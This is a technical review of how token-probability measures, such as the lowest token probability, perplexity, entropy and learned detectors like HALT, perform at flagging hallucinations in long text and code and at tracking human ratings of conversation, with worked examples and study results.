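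Teacher forcing may also explain the poor results, because the model that scores a reply may not be the one that wrote it. When Manakul and colleagues used one model's probabilities to judge another's text, the lowest token probability tended to be higher for worse text. For FELM, the models that supplied the probabilities were not necessarily the ones that wrote the replies, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.46 with Qwen2.5 to 0.54 with Llama-2. For RAGTruth, however, Qiao and colleagues scored replies with the same Llama-2 models that wrote them, and the AUROC was still below chance, at 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.34 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

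Teacher forcing doesn't always ruin the score. Qiao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 to score 443 Japanese answers based on reference passages, and the lowest-token score reached 0.66 and 0.74. On 2,699 English-to-Thai translations, it reached 0.59 and 0.61, while perplexity reached 0.69 and 0.70. These figures are less certain than those for the large question collections, because only 28 of the Japanese answers and 102 of the translations contained hallucinations. But they suggest that FELM's results would probably have been unimpressive even with the original probabilities.

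FELM also shows that token probabilities carry some information about whether a long text is correct. Perplexity did better than the minimum, at 0.57, and mean token entropy better still, at 0.63. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, averaged over the reply. The minimum leaves out most of this information. None of these measures would be good enough to approve a long reply without checking it.

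### Scoring long text in pieces

A long reply can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and a single minimum for the whole reply can't show which are wrong. Manakul and colleagues scored each sentence separately, and in their test the lowest token probability in a sentence separated right from wrong better than guessing. A natural next step is to score each claim.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them, and applies it to biographies. A model first writes a biography, then breaks it into short statements that each contain one fact. If its confidence in a statement is below a chosen threshold, it replaces the statement with the most specific version it is confident about. For example, "born in Warsaw" might become "born in Poland". The model then puts the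 statements back together as prose.

The method needs a confidence score that ranks false statements below true ones, so Goren and colleagues compared several. They tested them on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that is much larger than the models Qiao and colleagues used. A separate program checked each statement against Wikipedia. Among the scores based on log-probabilities, the average worked best, with an AUROC of 0.69, ahead of the minimum, the median and various measures of spread. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number did better, at 0.74. Asking it whether each statement was true and using the probability of "True" as the score gave only 0.35.

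This is evidence against the minimum even when the pieces are short. However, the statements were reworded versions of the biography, so Goren and colleagues had to feed them back into the model to get a probability for each token instead of using the original log-probabilities. An unusual phrase introduced by the rewording could lower a statement's minimum without making the statement less true, and it would affect the average less.

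A score of this quality can still be useful. Making uncertain statements vaguer balanced accuracy and detail better than deleting them when average log-probability was used to judge uncertainty. The error rate, averaged over all levels of detail, was 52% for vaguer statements and 72% for deletion. Both rates are high because the model's original biographies contained many errors.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares short and long text more directly, although it uses token entropy rather than the lowest token probability. The task was to identify individual made-up entities, such as names and dates, in the output of two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For short quiz answers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. For long factual texts, the figures were 0.74 and 0.71, and for long answers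 about health they were 0.67 and 0.65. Entropy was therefore still better than guessing on long text, but it separated made-up entities from real ones much less well than on quiz answers. The figures fell for the 70-billion-parameter model too, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

### Computer code

Programs are a useful test of whether length itself is the problem, because they are often longer than a quiz answer but can still be marked objectively by running them. *Functional Entropy* covers 1,711 programming problems and five commercial models from Google and OpenAI. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and an SQL database query if it returned the same output as a reference solution.

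The table gives average AUROCs over the five models. Functional entropy is the researchers' own method. It samples ten more programs, uses a model to judge which of them would behave identically, and measures how much their behavior varies.

| Language | Problems | Lowest-token score | Mean log-probability | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Java | 386 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
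| SQL | 270 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The minimum beat the mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the minimum scored 0.76 and the mean 0.58. Functional entropy did better in most cases, but it needs many more model calls. The researchers suggest that SQL's strict syntax may make tokens highly probable whether or not the query is right. They also think Java's boilerplate makes the sampled programs more alike, which leaves methods such as functional entropy fewer differences to measure.

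They also tested a variation on the minimum that uses the position where the model's top candidate tokens are closest in probability, regardless of which one it wrote. This was the best of the token-probability measures in 12 of the 15 combinations. On Python it ranged from 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the lowest-token score. A developer whose service returns the probabilities of several candidate tokens could use this measure with almost no extra computation.

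One plausible reason the minimum works on programs but not on long prose is that a single wrong choice, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", can make a whole program fail its tests, just as one wrong name can make a quiz answer wrong. A biography doesn't depend on a single choice in this way, and it gives the model many chances to choose an unusual word without doing any harm. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied length while keeping everything else the same.

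For now, the evidence supports using the lowest-token score to decide which short answers to check first, particularly when each answer depends on one name, number or date. A developer should first test it on the model in question, because the results for Qwen2.5 show that it can fail even on short answers. It is also a reasonable check on code and takes little compute. For a whole summary, article or biography, a high score is little or no reason to trust the text.

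## Why does one unlikely token mislead, and can the score be repaired?

A minimum depends on a single token, so anything that makes a token unlikely can lower the score, whether or not the reply is wrong. Long replies, rare names, synonyms and throwaway words all do this. Researchers have proposed repairs for each problem but tried several only on other scores, such as the mean log-probability.

### Long replies

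Suppose that each token in a correct reply has a 2% chance of getting a probability below 0.1. It then has a 98% chance of staying at or above 0.1. If the tokens are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them stay there is 0.98 to the power n, so the chance of at least one low token is

$$P = 1 - 0.98^n$$

A cutoff at 0.1 would therefore flag 33% of correct 20-token replies and 98% of correct 200-token replies. To flag only a third of the 200-token replies, a developer would have to lower the cutoff until only 0.2% of tokens fell below it.

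Real tokens aren't independent, and unlikely ones tend to cluster, because a reply on an obscure subject may contain many of them and a routine reply none. Suppose half of all replies contain no unlikely tokens and the other half contain them at a rate of 4%. The overall rate is still 2%, but only 50% of 200-token replies include an unlikely token, not the 98% given by the formula. The formula therefore overestimates the share of replies affected when unlikely tokens cluster. Even without independence, though, adding tokens to a reply can only lower its minimum probability or leave it unchanged.

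Qiao and colleagues found that, as expected, correct short answers with more words tended to look riskier when scored by their lowest token probability. The average Spearman correlation between word count and risk was 0.22. For perplexity, the correlation was −0.08.

One repair is to compare each reply with what is normal for its length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, take a batch of outputs and fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the number of tokens |y|:

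$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta$$

The corrected score is the actual score minus the predicted score, u − û. The same correction would work with the lowest-token score. Suppose the line predicts −1.7 for a 20-token reply and −3.5 for a 200-token one. A short reply that scores −2.2 is then 0.5 worse than predicted, and a long reply that scores −3.0 is 0.5 better. The long reply therefore ranks higher after the correction, although its raw score is lower.

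Length is sometimes a clue to quality. In a test on school mathematics problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems take more steps. Removing every effect of length would discard this clue. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and use it to restore the real trend. Fitting this line requires some outputs that people or a program have already graded. Translations didn't need the second line, because their quality hardly varied with length.

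They tested the correction by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. They scored each uncertainty measure on a scale where 0 means no better than discarding at random and 1 means discarding the worst outputs first. The correction helped most with the total log-probability of a translation, which falls with every added token. The score for total log-probability rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on average, depending on how they measured translation quality. For example, it rose from 0.19 to 0.47 for Finnish to English with Llama 3.1 8B.

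Perplexity also improved, by 0.02 to 0.05 on translations and 0.09 on the mathematics problems. Dividing by length, which is meant to remove length effects, had overcorrected and made longer outputs look more certain. These two measures improved by only 0.01 to 0.03 on news summaries.

Vashurin and colleagues didn't test the lowest-token score. The score probably needs a correction of this kind, but a straight line may not fit it well. The lowest token probability usually falls quickly over the first few tokens and more slowly after that, so going from 20 tokens to 40 may lower it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the length instead would be a sensible first attempt. Vashurin and colleagues also warn that a straight line may be too simple for dialogue, where uncertainty may rise and fall in phases.

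Length can't fully explain the poor results on RAGTruth, a collection of long replies written from source material. Qiao and colleagues paired replies that contained a hallucination with clean replies of similar length from the same task and model. They scored each reply by the average confidence of its two least likely words, a measure similar to the lowest-token score. The hallucinated reply looked riskier in only 43% of 8,142 pairs, so even a perfect correction for length would probably not make the lowest-token score useful on these texts.

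### Rare names and odd token splits

A correct surname may get a low probability just because few texts mention it, and a model may split it into tokens at an odd place. Lowest span confidence, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose, tries to stop such isolated dips from deciding the score. It works as follows:

1. Turn each log-probability back into a probability.
2. Join the tokens into words. A word is any stretch of text without a space, so punctuation stays attached.
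3. Average the token probabilities within each word.
4. Average each word with the one after it.
5. Take the lowest of these pair averages.

If there is only one word, its average is the score. Qiao and colleagues then take the negative logarithm, so that a higher number means more risk. Here is the method applied to the sentence "Ms Achterberg chairs the board.", with invented probabilities:

| Word | Token probabilities | Word average | Average with next word |
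|---|---|---|---|
| Ms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Achterberg | 0.04, 0.85, 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| chairs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| the | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| board. | 0.82, 0.98 | 0.90 | |

The lowest token probability is 0.04, but the lowest span confidence is 0.66. In a hypothetical second sentence, "Ms Jones abruptly resigned yesterday.", "abruptly" has a probability of 0.08, "resigned" has 0.12 and every other token has at least 0.40. Its lowest token probability is 0.08 and its lowest span confidence is 0.10, so the Jones sentence is safer than the first by lowest token probability but much riskier by lowest span confidence.

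This is an improvement if Ms Achterberg does chair the board, because the low probability was then just noise. If someone else does, the low probability of the first token of her name was the best warning available, and averaging has obscured it. This is the "Joe Biden" problem again, where the near-certain second half of a name masks the low probability of the first half. Punctuation can have the same effect. If the one-word answer "Lima." has a probability of 0.10 for the name and 0.98 for the full stop, its lowest span confidence is 0.54.

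The method works best when the model is unsure of several words in a row. One RAGTruth reply said that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, but the source passages said that India opposed American involvement. The reply's perplexity was unremarkable, but the pair "opposed Indian" had an average probability of about 0.3%, which put the reply among the riskiest 0.1% of its group.

Qiao and colleagues also artificially lowered the confidence of chosen words. Lowering the confidence of two neighbouring words in a short answer raised the risk score by 1.65 on average, but applying the same total reduction to a single word raised it by only 0.49. The change in method raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 on the main short-answer tests and from 0.43 to 0.59 on RAGTruth.

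The result on long texts depends heavily on how the confidences of each pair of neighbouring words are averaged. If two words have confidences of 0.001 and 0.9, their ordinary average is 0.45, but their geometric average (the square root of their product) is 0.03, so one very unlikely word can still dominate. Using the geometric average made almost no difference on short answers, but it lowered the AUROC on the long texts in RAGTruth from 0.59 to 0.38.

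Wider windows helped on long texts but hurt on short ones. Widening the window from two words to five raised the AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.62 but lowered the short-answer average to 0.75, no better than the plain lowest-token score. Averaging over each sentence and taking the lowest average reached 0.67 on RAGTruth but only 0.60 on SQuAD, compared with 0.78 for two-word windows. The long texts seem to contain a weak signal spread over many words, which a score based on the least likely token will miss.

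The method also relies on spaces. Japanese is usually written without them, and 229 of the 443 Japanese answers that Qiao and colleagues tested were treated as a single "word". For those answers, the lowest span confidence is just the average probability of all the tokens.

### Several good ways to continue

A model asked to name a president has dozens of right answers, so even its top choice can have a low probability. In an example from *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 gave its most likely choice, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377. When it was asked about the future of the universe, which physicists haven't settled, the probability was very high, apparently because the model had learned only one hypothesis. A score based on probabilities would therefore be higher for the speculation than for the president's name.

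Ma and colleagues blame the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. A model might see one question three times in training, with a different answer each time, and another question 3,000 times, with its answers split evenly between three. In both cases the model may give each answer a probability of about a third, although its training data contained far more evidence about the second question. In their view, the logits reflect the amount of evidence, and normalising them discards that information.

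Their alternative, LogTokU, uses the logits directly. At each position it takes the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, and adds them up to get α₀. It treats these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Two formulas follow. The first measures how evenly the evidence is divided between the candidate tokens, which the researchers call aleatoric uncertainty:

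$$AU = \psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\psi(\alpha_k + 1)$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The second formula measures how little evidence there is altogether, which they call epistemic uncertainty:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), so a token counts as unreliable only when both are fairly high. A comma that could equally well have been "and" stays reliable because the evidence for it is divided but plentiful. To score a whole reply, Ma and colleagues average the reliability of the least reliable tokens. This is the bottom-K mean with reliability in place of log-probability, where K is the number of tokens averaged, not the number of candidates.

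The logit pairs 20 and 18, and 30 and 28, both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With these two candidates, AU is 0.68 for both pairs, but EU falls from 0.050 for the first pair to 0.033 for the second, so reliability rises from about 29 to 44. That AU is close to the two-candidate maximum of 0.69, so the formula treats the choice as nearly a tie, even though one token is seven times as likely as the other. LogTokU therefore adds the evidence missing from the usual probabilities and also measures the competition between tokens in a different way.

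A bigger problem is that adding 10 to every logit doesn't change what the model writes, so it's unclear why their overall level should mean anything. Ma and colleagues reply that training limits the size of the logits. They rewrite the usual training objective as a sum of terms, one of which resembles the penalty on large logits in models built to measure evidence. The algebra is correct, but the terms still add up to the original objective, which stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount. The level may carry information for other reasons, but only experiments can settle that.

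Their experiments are encouraging. They tested six Llama models on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions that invite misconceptions, and counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The bottom-K mean of log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, with an average of 0.65. LogTokU did better with every model, with a range of 0.70 to 0.80 and an average of 0.73. Replacing log-probabilities with entropy, which needs no theory of evidence, raised the average to 0.67, about a third of the gain.

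Another experiment is closer to the problem of the presidents. The models labelled the emotion in tweets that could have more than one correct label, and whether they added a second label depended on an uncertainty score. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, decisions based on EU earned a normalised score of 86%, compared with 75% for entropy and 74% for probability. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 98%, 95% and 93%. The logits seemed to help distinguish a model that could give several correct answers from one that could give none.

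However, few developers can use LogTokU with a commercial model. Services that return token scores usually return log-probabilities, which don't preserve the overall level of the logits.

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, propose a simpler repair that needs only probabilities. They sort the candidate tokens from most to least likely and find the last large drop in probability. The tokens above the drop form a dominant group, and if the model wrote one of them, that token gets the group's total probability. Suppose a comma has a probability of 0.35, "like" 0.30, "such" 0.25 and the next candidate 0.03. If the model writes "such", its probability counts as 0.90 instead of 0.25, which raises its log-probability from −1.39 to −0.11.

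Dinh and Niehues averaged these boosted probabilities over each output and compared them with measures of quality for translation, summaries and mathematics problems. The average Pearson correlation was 0.29 for their score, 0.22 for mean token entropy and 0.09 for the probability of the whole output. The last comparison favours their method, because the probability of a whole output falls with length and they did not average it as they did their own score.

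They also ran a test unaffected by length, using translations where people had marked each word as good or bad. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, boosting slightly raised agreement with those marks, from 0.11 to 0.13 for one model and from 0.14 to 0.16 for another.

Boosting can also hide errors, because the method can't distinguish several good phrasings from several competing guesses. After "John Smith is a", a model might give "lawyer", "teacher" and "footballer" a probability of 0.3 each. Manakul and colleagues wanted the minimum to pick up this kind of split as a warning, but boosting would raise the score to 0.9. Dinh and Niehues found a similar failure with Whisper Tiny, a small speech model, which translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the dominant group was "are", "have" and "go", all fluent but unrelated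 to the Chinese sentence.

In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) score whole outputs instead of single tokens. They have the model produce its 100 most likely outputs and test whether a few are much more likely than the rest. One of their scores divides the probability of the best output by that of a middling one. Another rescales all 100 probabilities and adds up their squares. These scores tracked quality better than earlier methods on six of nine datasets with BART, a small older model, and on four with Flan-T5. For German–English translation with BART, their correlation with quality was 0.65, compared with 0.03 for average token probability. With Flan-T5, it was 0.21 at best, compared with 0.37 for average token probability. Producing 100 outputs also takes far more computation than scoring one.

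### Words that don't matter

Many unlikely tokens have nothing to do with whether the reply is right. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A good answer might repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin, but neither detail affects whether the question has been answered. One remedy is to give each token a weight w_i and add up the weighted log-probabilities:

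$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Equal weights give the mean log-probability. The methods differ in how they choose the weights.

SAR, as Lin and colleagues describe it, deletes one token at a time and uses a second model to measure how much the reply's meaning changes. A token whose removal changes the meaning a lot gets a high weight. But many tokens are fragments of words, so deleting one leaves nonsense for the second model to process. A 200-token reply also requires 200 comparisons.

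MARS uses a separate model with about 109 million parameters, trained to estimate which phrases matter to the answer. It averaged an AUROC of 0.64 on Qiao and colleagues' short-answer tests. MARS was at a disadvantage on questions about a passage, because its importance model didn't see the passage. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which have no passage, it averaged 0.77, barely above perplexity's 0.76 and below the 0.81 of the lowest-token score, which needs no second model.

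Lin and colleagues' method, contextualized sequence likelihood, takes the weights from the model that wrote the answer. It uses attention, the internal values that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and record how much attention each token of the answer receives just before the model gives its verdict. They don't use the verdict itself. When they changed a question from "what" to "when", attention moved towards the date in the same answer.

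A model has many separate attention units, called heads (Mistral-7B has 1,024), and most of them don't help here. Lin and colleagues tested each head's weights on a set of answers marked right or wrong and kept the ten heads that best separated the two. The ranking of heads barely changed between two sets of questions (Spearman correlation above 0.97). They report that the weighted score beat ordinary sequence likelihood on three question-answering collections. But the method requires marked answers (they used 1,000 for each experiment) and access to the model's internals, so it isn't an option for most commercial systems.

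These methods all repair an average. The obvious equivalent for a minimum is to ignore tokens whose weight is below some threshold and take the lowest probability among the rest. Varshney and colleagues did something similar by limiting the minimum to names, dates and other key phrases, and it found false sentences somewhat better. This is the easiest repair in the group to try with ordinary log-probabilities.

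### Where an error begins

A false statement usually covers several tokens, and they aren't equally easy to detect. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) took RAGTruth replies from four open models and compared the tokens in passages that people had marked as hallucinated with tokens from the rest of the text. Entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens every measure they used had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. Half of the passages were longer than about six to eight tokens, so most hallucinated tokens were later ones that looked almost normal.

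This makes sense if the model's choice comes at the start of the error. Once it has written the wrong surname or year, the rest of the phrase is easy to predict, which is also an argument for using the minimum instead of an average.

The least likely token in a RAGTruth reply almost never fell inside a marked passage, partly because an AUROC of 0.8 isn't high enough to find one token among hundreds. In a reply with 200 normal tokens, about 40 would still look more uncertain than the start of the error. Snel and Oh also found that the signal varied greatly from one reply to the next.

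One comparison left out the first token of each reply because its probabilities follow a different pattern whether or not it is part of an error. Leaving it out is also worth considering when scoring replies by their lowest token probability, at least for long replies. In a one-word answer, the first token may be the only one that matters.

If no single position is reliable, a program could learn what errors look like from the whole sequence. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the log-probabilities as a time series. At each step, its detector receives the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and a few quantities calculated from them, such as how evenly probability was spread among the tokens the model didn't write. A small neural network reads the series in both directions, averages the 15% of steps with the strongest internal signal, and estimates the chance that the reply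 contains an error. This resembles a bottom-K mean, except that the network has learned which steps to include.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 marked replies and tested it on ten kinds of task. Six of these, including mathematics, code and world knowledge, were absent from the training data. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. HALT scored 0.67, while the best classifier that used only summary statistics of each reply scored 0.43. Other networks that read the whole sequence scored at least 0.55, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the order of the tokens rather than from HALT's design.

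HALT still scored 0.59 with only one log-probability per step, which is about as much information as the lowest-token score starts with. Taking only the minimum therefore discards much useful information. HALT also measured more than length, since it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for length alone.

HALT's AUROC of 0.72 on this mixture of tasks is useful but not high. The developer must also collect labeled replies and train a separate detector for each model, while using the lowest token probability requires neither. HALT makes most sense for someone who runs one model for a long time and already has people checking some of its output.

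### Errors that the model makes with confidence

None of these repairs can help much when every token is highly probable. If every token in a false reply has a probability of at least 0.99, the reply's lowest token log-probability is between about −0.01 and 0, and so are its mean log-probability, its bottom-K mean and any weighted average. A true reply whose tokens are all this probable scores in the same range. Log-probabilities vary between identical requests, so any difference between the two replies would be too small to rely on.

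More elaborate methods have the same limit. Lowest span confidence averages numbers that are all close to 1. Boosting can only raise a probability that is already high. HALT also uses the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write, but when the written token has a probability of 0.99, those add up to only 0.01. If a true reply and a false one have the same sequence of probabilities, any formula that uses only those probabilities gives them the same score.

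This argument doesn't apply to LogTokU, because it uses the overall level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. But if that level reflects how often similar text appeared in the model's training data, LogTokU should assign plenty of evidence to a popular misconception, such as the mirror superstition.

Results for real errors are about as poor as this reasoning suggests. The lowest-token score caught only 3.6% of RAGTruth's confident hallucinations. Qiao and colleagues tested four other scores in the same way, and the best, lowest span confidence, caught 9.4%, which is still no better than flagging replies at random. Perplexity caught none, as expected, since the researchers had used low perplexity to choose the group.

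Flores and colleagues found the same kind of failure in translations between Filipino and English. In some, the model's confidence was high even though it had mistranslated a few key terms, which changed the meaning of the sentence.

To catch such errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the reply's probabilities, such as web search results or the source document. Comparing the reply about baking hard-boiled eggs with the source passages would have exposed its error.

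## Does the score follow what people value in a conversation?

A search found no studies that compare the lowest-token score, or its average over many replies, with people's ratings of open conversation. Whether the score tracks the quality of a chat is therefore an open question. The evidence is indirect and comes from other probability measures, from stories and web text, and from conversations with a right answer or a task to complete. CoQA's questions come from conversations, but each has a reference answer, so the results on it are also indirect evidence.

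The closest study is *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?* by Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023). They collected ratings of 776 replies to small talk from Persona-Chat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters. People wrote some of the replies, and a version of GPT-2 wrote the rest. Raters judged whether each reply was related to the conversation, whether it encouraged the other person to continue and whether it was interesting.

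The researchers compared these ratings with mean surprisal, which is the mean log-probability with its sign reversed. The correlations were only 0.13 in size for relatedness, 0.10 for encouraging the conversation and 0.01 for interest. Mean surprisal therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any of the ratings. The minimum does better than the average on short answers, but there are reasons to expect it to do worse in conversation.

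### Why a dull reply can score best

Conversation is hard to score by probability because many different replies can be good and the most predictable ones tend to be dull. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their elderly greyhound has just climbed the stairs for the first time. The table compares two possible replies, with invented probabilities.

| | Bland reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | That's great! I'm so happy for you both. | What a triumph for those spindly legs! Did he get a biscuit? |
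| Least likely token | "both", 0.30 | "spindly", 0.004 |
| Lowest-token score | −1.20 | −5.52 |
| Relevance | Fits, but would fit a wedding just as well | Fits this dog |
| Interest | Low | Higher, and it asks a question |
| Truth | Claims happiness, which is doubtful for a program | Greyhounds do have thin legs |

The bland reply scores far higher, though most dog owners would probably prefer the warm one. Replacing "spindly" with "thin" would raise the warm reply's score to −3.00 if "thin" had a probability of 0.05 and every other token had at least 0.10, but it would not make the reply truer or kinder.

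Changing "biscuit" to "chocolate", which is poisonous to dogs, would make the warm reply much worse. But if "chocolate" had a probability of 0.02, the score would stay at −5.52, because "spindly" would still be the least likely token. If the second-lowest probability in the original reply were 0.10, the bottom-2 mean would fall from −3.91 to −4.72. That is the right direction, but the bottom-2 mean would also rank the original, harmless reply well below the bland one.

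Dull replies can do well when raters judge only whether a reply makes sense. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot, and compared it with GenericBot, a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real conversational model. When they also judged whether replies were specific to the conversation, GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%.

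Nobody would want to talk for long to a language model that behaved like GenericBot. Yet its average minimum score would be about 0, the best possible, because it would give every token it wrote a probability of nearly 1.

Researchers were already trying to get rid of such replies before today's chatbots appeared. Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, proposed a measure that treats high probability as a fault. During training, they average the probabilities that the model gives to each token in its vocabulary, over every position in a batch of conversations. They call the result D′ and use it to update a running average, D:

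$$D \leftarrow 0.01\,D' + 0.99\,D$$

Tokens with a high value in D are those the model favours whatever the conversation is about. A penalty then discourages the model from favouring them again. The penalty is the dot product of D and D′, which multiplies each token's two values and adds up the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, D might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A batch with the same averages gets a penalty of 0.46, while a batch that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.33.

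Niu and Bansal tested this on conversations about technical problems with Ubuntu, an operating system. Raters gave the basic model average scores of 3.46 for plausibility and 2.62 for richness of content. With the penalty, the scores rose to 3.62 and 3.34, so the replies became more informative without becoming less plausible. Another version, which used a label to set how unusual the reply should be, scored higher, at 3.83 and 3.47. These were small networks of a kind that developers no longer use for chatbots, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

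AVGOUT and the lowest-token score measure slightly different things. AVGOUT concerns tokens that are common across all conversations, while the lowest-token score concerns how likely a token is at one point in one reply, where even a common word such as "know" can be very unlikely.

The results might suggest reversing the lowest-token score to prefer replies with an unlikely token, but this could reward mistakes as well as lively words. Both can have a low probability, so the score can't distinguish them. Niu and Bansal found that their models sometimes earned a better diversity score by misspelling words, because typos are rarer than the correct spellings.

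### Ratings that rise and then fall

If people dislike both dull replies and nonsense, the best replies should have a middling probability. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested this by giving a version of GPT-2 the opening words of web texts and selecting 100 continuations that ranged from very likely to very unlikely. They had 146 raters grade the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

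Average ratings rose with the continuation's total log-probability up to about −58, then fell. The researchers call this fall the likelihood trap. Every continuation in their main experiments had 30 tokens, and at that length the turning point is a mean log-probability of −1.94 per token, or a typical token probability of about 14%.

Their examples include poor continuations with both high and low probability. For a text about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a total log-probability of −74, while one with −14 mostly repeated the opening words. For another text, a continuation with −229 was a string of broken names and symbols. Repetition is easy to predict once it has started, so a repetitive reply may contain no very unlikely token after the first few words. An obviously bad reply would then have a high lowest-token score.

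However, fewer than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produced by plain random sampling were probable enough to pass the turning point. For nearly all the others, a higher probability tended to mean a better rating. The fall in ratings beyond that point matters most for systems that strongly favour likely tokens, for example by using a low temperature. Chatbot training also changes a model's probabilities, so the turning point for a current chatbot could be somewhere else.

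Zhang and colleagues also tried to exploit the rising part of the curve, using a method that discarded texts beyond the turning point and favoured the more likely ones among the rest. It performed poorly compared with ordinary methods that choose one token at a time. Discarding the texts beyond the turning point was therefore not enough to make the likelihood of a whole text a good guide to its quality.

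Why should ratings peak in the middle? Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation based on information theory. They define the information in a text y as

$$I(y) = -\log q(y)$$

where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The model's entropy, H(q), is the average information in texts drawn at random from the model. The hypothesis is that text seems human when I(y) is close to H(q). Text with much less information is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow.

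A biased coin shows why a typical result can differ from the most likely one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten flips is ten heads, with a probability of 0.6%, yet someone who saw it would find it odd. Any particular sequence with six heads and four tails has a probability of only 0.12%, but there are 210 of them, so together they have a probability of 25%.

Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on more than 3,000 stories and news summaries, which raters scored from 0 to 7. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples. Human texts and the best-rated model texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did. Ratings were also higher inside this range than outside it.

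The study shows that text can be too predictable, but it hardly tests how quickly ratings fall as text becomes less predictable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than those in the range, because most of the methods used to generate the texts favour likely tokens. The nonsense in Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues' sample suggests that ratings do eventually fall. Neither study included ratings of conversation.

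The lowest-token score might follow a similar curve. A developer could then compare a reply's score with the usual score for the prompt, instead of preferring the reply with the highest score. Suppose ten sampled replies to the message about the greyhound had lowest-token scores averaging −4.5. The warm reply, at −5.52, would be much closer to that average than the bland one, at −1.20. This method would require generating several extra replies for each message, and it would still not distinguish a typo from a well-chosen word.

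Venkatraman and colleagues studied how unevenly surprisal is spread over a reply, which is closer to measuring the lowest token probability. If two replies have the same average surprisal, the more uneven one usually has the lower minimum probability.

Human-written replies were more uneven than those from any of the GPT-2 settings. Raters also tended to prefer the more uneven replies among those with similarly high or similarly low average surprisal. In one of the paper's examples, a stranger says hello and asks how the other person is. The reply "i'm doing well. how are you?" was almost perfectly even and got the lowest possible rating for interest, while a more uneven human-written reply that mentioned volunteering got the highest.

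A low minimum may therefore sometimes be a good sign in conversation, but the evidence is weak. The groups with the most extreme surprisal contained 12 to 24 replies each. The researchers also calculated 36 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

### Why Meena's strong correlation is a different result

A prominent study by Adiwardana and colleagues may seem to contradict all this. They trained many versions of Meena and compared each version's perplexity with ratings of its conversation. The rating was the average of the percentage of replies that were sensible and the percentage that were specific. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings when people chatted freely with the versions (an R² of 0.93), and 94% on 1,477 prepared conversations. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, while human conversation scored 86%.

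But the researchers calculated this perplexity from replies that people had written, so it measures how well each version of Meena predicted what a person would say next, not how confident Meena was in its own replies. The best version's perplexity of 10.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 10%, so even that version gave fairly low probabilities to ordinary human conversation.

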